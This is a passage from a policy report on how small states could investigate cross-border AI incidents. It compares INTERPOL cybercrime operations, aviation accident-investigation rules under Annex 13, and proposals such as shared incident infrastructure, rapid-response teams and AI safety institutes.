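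The two Serengeti operations account for about 95% of the money, and a few very large cases may explain much of that. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) attributes 65,000 of the nearly 88,000 victims in Serengeti 2.0 to a single investment fraud in Zambia. The figures for Serengeti III come from INTERPOL's *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026), and the list of participants comes from Amoussou's *INTERPOL mobilise 20 pays africains* (2026). Pogorelec's *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million* (2026) puts the linked losses at more than $385 million, so police recovered about 27% of what victims had lost, compared with about 10% in Red Card 2.0.

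These totals should be treated with some caution. Seized property does not always go to victims; Angola, for example, earmarked cryptocurrency mining equipment worth more than $37 million for its electricity supply. INTERPOL's publications are also inconsistent. Its African report for 2026, the source of the Contender figures, lists only 120 arrests for Serengeti 2.0 and places part of the operation in Uganda, which is not on the official list of participants.

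INTERPOL does not appear to publish how many of the people arrested were later charged or convicted. The African report recommends that national units track how many cases they resolve and how much of their evidence courts admit, which would be better measures than the number of arrests.

Once someone has worked out how to decrypt a ransomware variant, other countries can often reuse the method. During Operation Sentinel, investigators decrypted six variants, according to INTERPOL's *574 arrests and USD 3 million recovered in coordinated cybercrime operation* (2025). Two-thirds of African agencies say that victims in their countries cannot recover encrypted files, partly for lack of decryption tools.

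A state has to contribute to these operations to benefit from them. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* reports that, in the first Serengeti operation in 2024, countries sent in information on their open cases, which fed into 65 analytical reports. A state therefore needs to have noticed crimes and opened cases on them, and it needs officers who can spend weeks on those cases and laws that allow arrests.

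This arrangement would suit the investigation of a gang that uses cloned voices to defraud people in ten countries, but not of an incident like the Medicare breach, where there was no suspect to arrest. INTERPOL's constitution also forbids it to intervene in political or military matters, which could exclude some espionage by states.

### Regional hubs, shared laboratories and private analysts

GLACY-e has eight hub countries: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Ghana, Mauritius, the Philippines, Senegal, Sri Lanka and Tonga. They train officers from their regions and share tools and experience. The main programme is for states that have joined, or been invited to join, the Budapest Convention, though the Council of Europe may help others on request, mostly with legislation.

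The hubs mainly provide training, so a country that lacks someone to examine a seized laptop needs a different service. INTERPOL's African report recommends regional forensic centres for countries with few resources, but so far this is only a recommendation.

Countries have more reason to set up shared centres for AI investigations than for ordinary forensics, because AI cases are rarer. Suppose ten neighbouring states each have three cases a year that require examining a language model or an agent's logs. None of them could justify a full-time specialist. Together they would have 30 cases, enough for about four people at the Irish cybercrime bureau's rate of roughly seven cases per staff member.

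Each state would still need a law that lets it send evidence abroad and a court that accepts a foreign examiner's testimony. It would be safest to send a hashed copy of the disk and keep the original at home, although the copy may contain private information about people unconnected to the case. The members would also have to agree whose cases come first, or the host country's police might fill the queue with their own.

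Private companies already provide some of this expertise. Nine partners, including the security companies Fortinet, Group-IB and Kaspersky, supplied suspicious internet addresses and domains before Operation Serengeti 2.0 and trained investigators to use them. Five partners supplied data for Red Card 2.0, according to INTERPOL's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026). The police still had to turn these leads into evidence that a court would accept.

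None of the named partners in either operation is a frontier developer, so they can help find a scammer's server but not his conversations with a chatbot. INTERPOL could invite AI companies to join operations against fraud, where their interests mostly match those of the police. An investigation of a company's own agent would need a different arrangement.

### How air accident investigators divide the work

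Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the state where an aircraft accident happened leads the investigation. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state where the airline is based, may each send an accredited representative. These representatives can bring advisers, who often come from the manufacturer. They may examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the reading of the flight recorders, and comment on the draft report.

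Any state must give the lead investigators the relevant information it has if they ask for it. After an accident to an aircraft weighing more than 2,250 kilograms, the states of design and manufacture must also send a representative if the lead state requests one.

In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Ethiopia led the investigation but did not have the equipment to read the flight recorders, so it sent them to BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) represented the United States, where the aircraft was designed and built. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB and BEA objected publicly that it had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Ethiopia had used a foreign laboratory without giving up its right to reach its own conclusions,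 and readers could compare its account with the objections.

A state can also delegate all or part of an investigation to another state or a regional organisation, if both sides agree. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, home to most of the victims. Small states can pool their investigators permanently. The Banjul Accord Group's accident investigation agency, for instance, serves seven West African countries.

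The Convention lets every country lead an investigation, but it does not ensure that each one has the staff to finish it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for the Convention, audits states in eight areas of aviation safety. Accident investigation has repeatedly scored lowest or close to it, with a world average only a little above half of what the auditors look for. The airlines' trade association, IATA, reported in 2023 that only 96 of 214 accident investigations over the previous five years had met the Convention's requirements, and that only 31 had produced a report within a year. Airlines have their own interest in how investigations turn out, but the problem is clearly not confined to a few states.

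### What would and would not carry over to AI

The largest difference between investigating air crashes and AI incidents is who has the evidence. After a crash, the wreckage and recorders are usually in the country that leads the investigation, and the manufacturer needs that country's permission to see them. After an AI incident, the victim's government usually has to ask for the evidence, so the right to lead the investigation is less useful.

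Aviation law also requires large aircraft to carry recorders built to survive a crash. An AI agent's logs may be kept for only 30 days, or not at all. An international agreement on AI investigations would therefore need to specify what developers must record and how long they must keep it. Otherwise, investigators using the new right of access would often find no records.

The Chicago Convention binds almost every country, including the United States and China, but no treaty obliges either of them to help investigate an AI incident, apart from the general arrangements for criminal evidence. The United States has a public agency with expertise in aircraft, the NTSB, which can compel Boeing to produce records. There is no equivalent US agency for AI, so a foreign government would usually deal directly with the developer.

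It may also be unclear which state should lead. A plane crash normally happens in one place, whereas OpenAI had to notify organisations around the world. Australia might have led an inquiry into the Medicare portal, but if every affected country held its own inquiry, investigators would ask the same engineers the same questions. The affected states could choose one to lead and give the others the rights of accredited representatives.

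Some of the aviation rules could work without a worldwide treaty. A group of states could agree that the victim's country leads, that any member with relevant records must share them, that the lead can delegate technical work, and that everyone may publish a dissent. The agreement would spare the group from negotiating these points during an emergency. It would not bind a developer in California, but members could put the same access terms in their contracts with AI companies.

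### Proposals for sharing AI investigations

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published a proposal in May 2026 for incident infrastructure spread across several countries. Under the proposal, governments, international bodies and frontier companies would detect, prepare for and respond to incidents together. *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says the proposal has six pillars. One of the proposal's authors is affiliated with the center. In its wider work on incidents, The Future Society calls for common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated response.

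The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 discussion in London among 36 experts from 12 countries, without claiming that they agreed on everything. The experts observed that confidentiality clauses typically stop developers and deployers from seeing each other's data, so neither can trace a fault through the whole system. When nobody has to disclose where an AI system is in use, investigators often can't tell which system was involved or where else it is running. The recommendations include national incident databases and shared international repositories.

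A small state could learn from a shared repository that six other countries had reported the same fault. The repository would probably hold reports rather than raw logs, so the state would still need another way to obtain the logs.

Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, thinks that competition between the United States and China makes a strong agreement close to impossible for now, and that governments should prepare measures they can adopt quickly after a crisis. It gives the example of a draft American amendment on refrigerant gases, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

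Chatham House also recommends emergency channels between companies and governments, national powers to demand data quickly in a crisis, joint attribution by allies, and rapid-response teams of technical experts from several countries. These teams would help diagnose the threat and stop it from spreading. Chatham House considers allied countries the most feasible starting point because they already trust each other and have agreements to share intelligence. That is realistic, but the countries with the least expertise would have to wait longest for help. Gomez and colleagues would at least let an "alert" prompt other countries to offer help.

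### AI safety institutes as investigators

Chatham House suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could host the rapid-response teams. The network had ten members when it launched in November 2024, and Kenya was the only one from Africa. It was set up for research and testing rather than investigation, and its members have tested models together, including agents. It later took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes this work better.

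An institute's staff could still help an investigator by reading an agent's logs, running the same model version repeatedly, and checking whether the developer's explanation fits. They could also draft the request for evidence.

However, most institutes depend on developers for voluntary access. If an institute used that access to build a case against a developer, the company might be less open the next time. An institute could reduce this risk by agreeing with developers in advance on separate terms for incidents, including the use of different staff from those who test models before release. Developers would be more likely to accept terms limited to safety findings, but a prosecutor would then need to get the evidence another way.

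Money is the other obstacle. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that preparing for incidents attracts too little investment because everyone benefits while a few bear the cost. A British or Japanese institute that investigated an incident in Malawi for three months would be spending its taxpayers' money on a case that might never affect them. The strongest argument for doing so is that the same model is probably also in use in the institute's own country.

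The table below compares who would do what under each arrangement. The entries on payment are mostly inferences.

| Arrangement | Who would hold the evidence | Who could demand it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's shared infrastructure | Developers and deployers would keep the logs; repositories would hold reports | National authorities with a reporting law | Probably governments and international bodies |
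| Chatham House's rapid-response teams | The company and the victim | The affected government, if it has emergency powers and the company is within reach | The allied governments that supply the experts |
| AI safety institutes | Developers; an institute might keep test results | In most countries nobody, since access is voluntary | The institute's own government |
| A treaty like Annex 13 | The developer, with a duty on its home state to provide relevant information | The state leading the investigation | Each state for its own staff |

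Only the treaty would give a small state a claim on evidence in the developer's country, and it is the least likely of the four to exist soon.

### What the Paris Call and the UN appeal promise

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

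Alerts would help detect incidents. But if the promise to send them set no deadline, it would not clearly have forbidden OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the portal breach. The breach might also not have counted as "serious". And an alert does not give an investigator the right to see the logs behind it.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal does not oblige anyone to report an incident or help investigate one, but it gives small states an occasion to ask for such duties at the UN, where they have votes. Few of them would be included in an allied rapid-response team.

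Thirty countries and the EU have endorsed a separate Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The Future Society wants them to begin by agreeing on rules that outsiders can verify. Some of the tools needed to verify those rules would also help an investigator, such as a reliable way to prove which version of a model was running.

### Dependence, secrecy and delay

A state that borrows expertise also takes on its partner's priorities. Britain funds INTERPOL's African desk, and could cut that funding or favour operations against fraud with British victims. This conflict of interest is sharper with AI, because the country best placed to help often hosts the developer. Chatham House describes the American government as trying to shield its AI industry from regulation. A Ghanaian investigator might reasonably hesitate to let American officials decide what went wrong with an American company's AI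 agent.

Refusing help would usually be worse, because the investigator would then have to rely on the developer's account, and the developer has the same conflict of interest and faces less public scrutiny. She can limit her dependence on the helping country by keeping a copy of all the evidence, asking a second country to check the main finding, and reserving the right to publish her own conclusions, as Ethiopia did.

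Developers worry about candour as well as trade secrets and security. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry body, distinguishes continuing to exchange safety information from reporting incidents, and warns that confusing the two could damage a collaborative safety culture. This warning is partly self-interested, but aviation also protects candour. Annex 13 restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings, and a similar rule for AI could let investigators read an agent's full logs while keeping sensitive passages out of the public report.

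Developers have shown they can share some secrets with one another. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement linked to the Forum that covers vulnerabilities, threats to frontier models and dangerous capabilities, but found the details of how the agreement is used unclear. A victim's government needs much the same information, but developers know it less well, and it may be less able to keep the information safe. A shared repository would also attract hackers, which is a good reason to keep raw logs out of it.

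Regional bodies could be too slow for evidence that lasts only 30 days. In INTERPOL's African survey, 72% of respondents reported slow data exchange between agencies, and according to the report, regional bodies lack the authority, funding and equipment to coordinate sustained operations. A new regional body for AI would probably start with the same weaknesses.

National authorities should therefore do the urgent work themselves. A police officer can send a preservation request the same afternoon, without going through a regional committee, and leave the slower analysis to a shared laboratory. Even without first agreeing on how to regulate AI, two neighbouring governments could agree now on who may carry a disk image across the border, how quickly the laboratory must start, and whether its examiner will testify by video.
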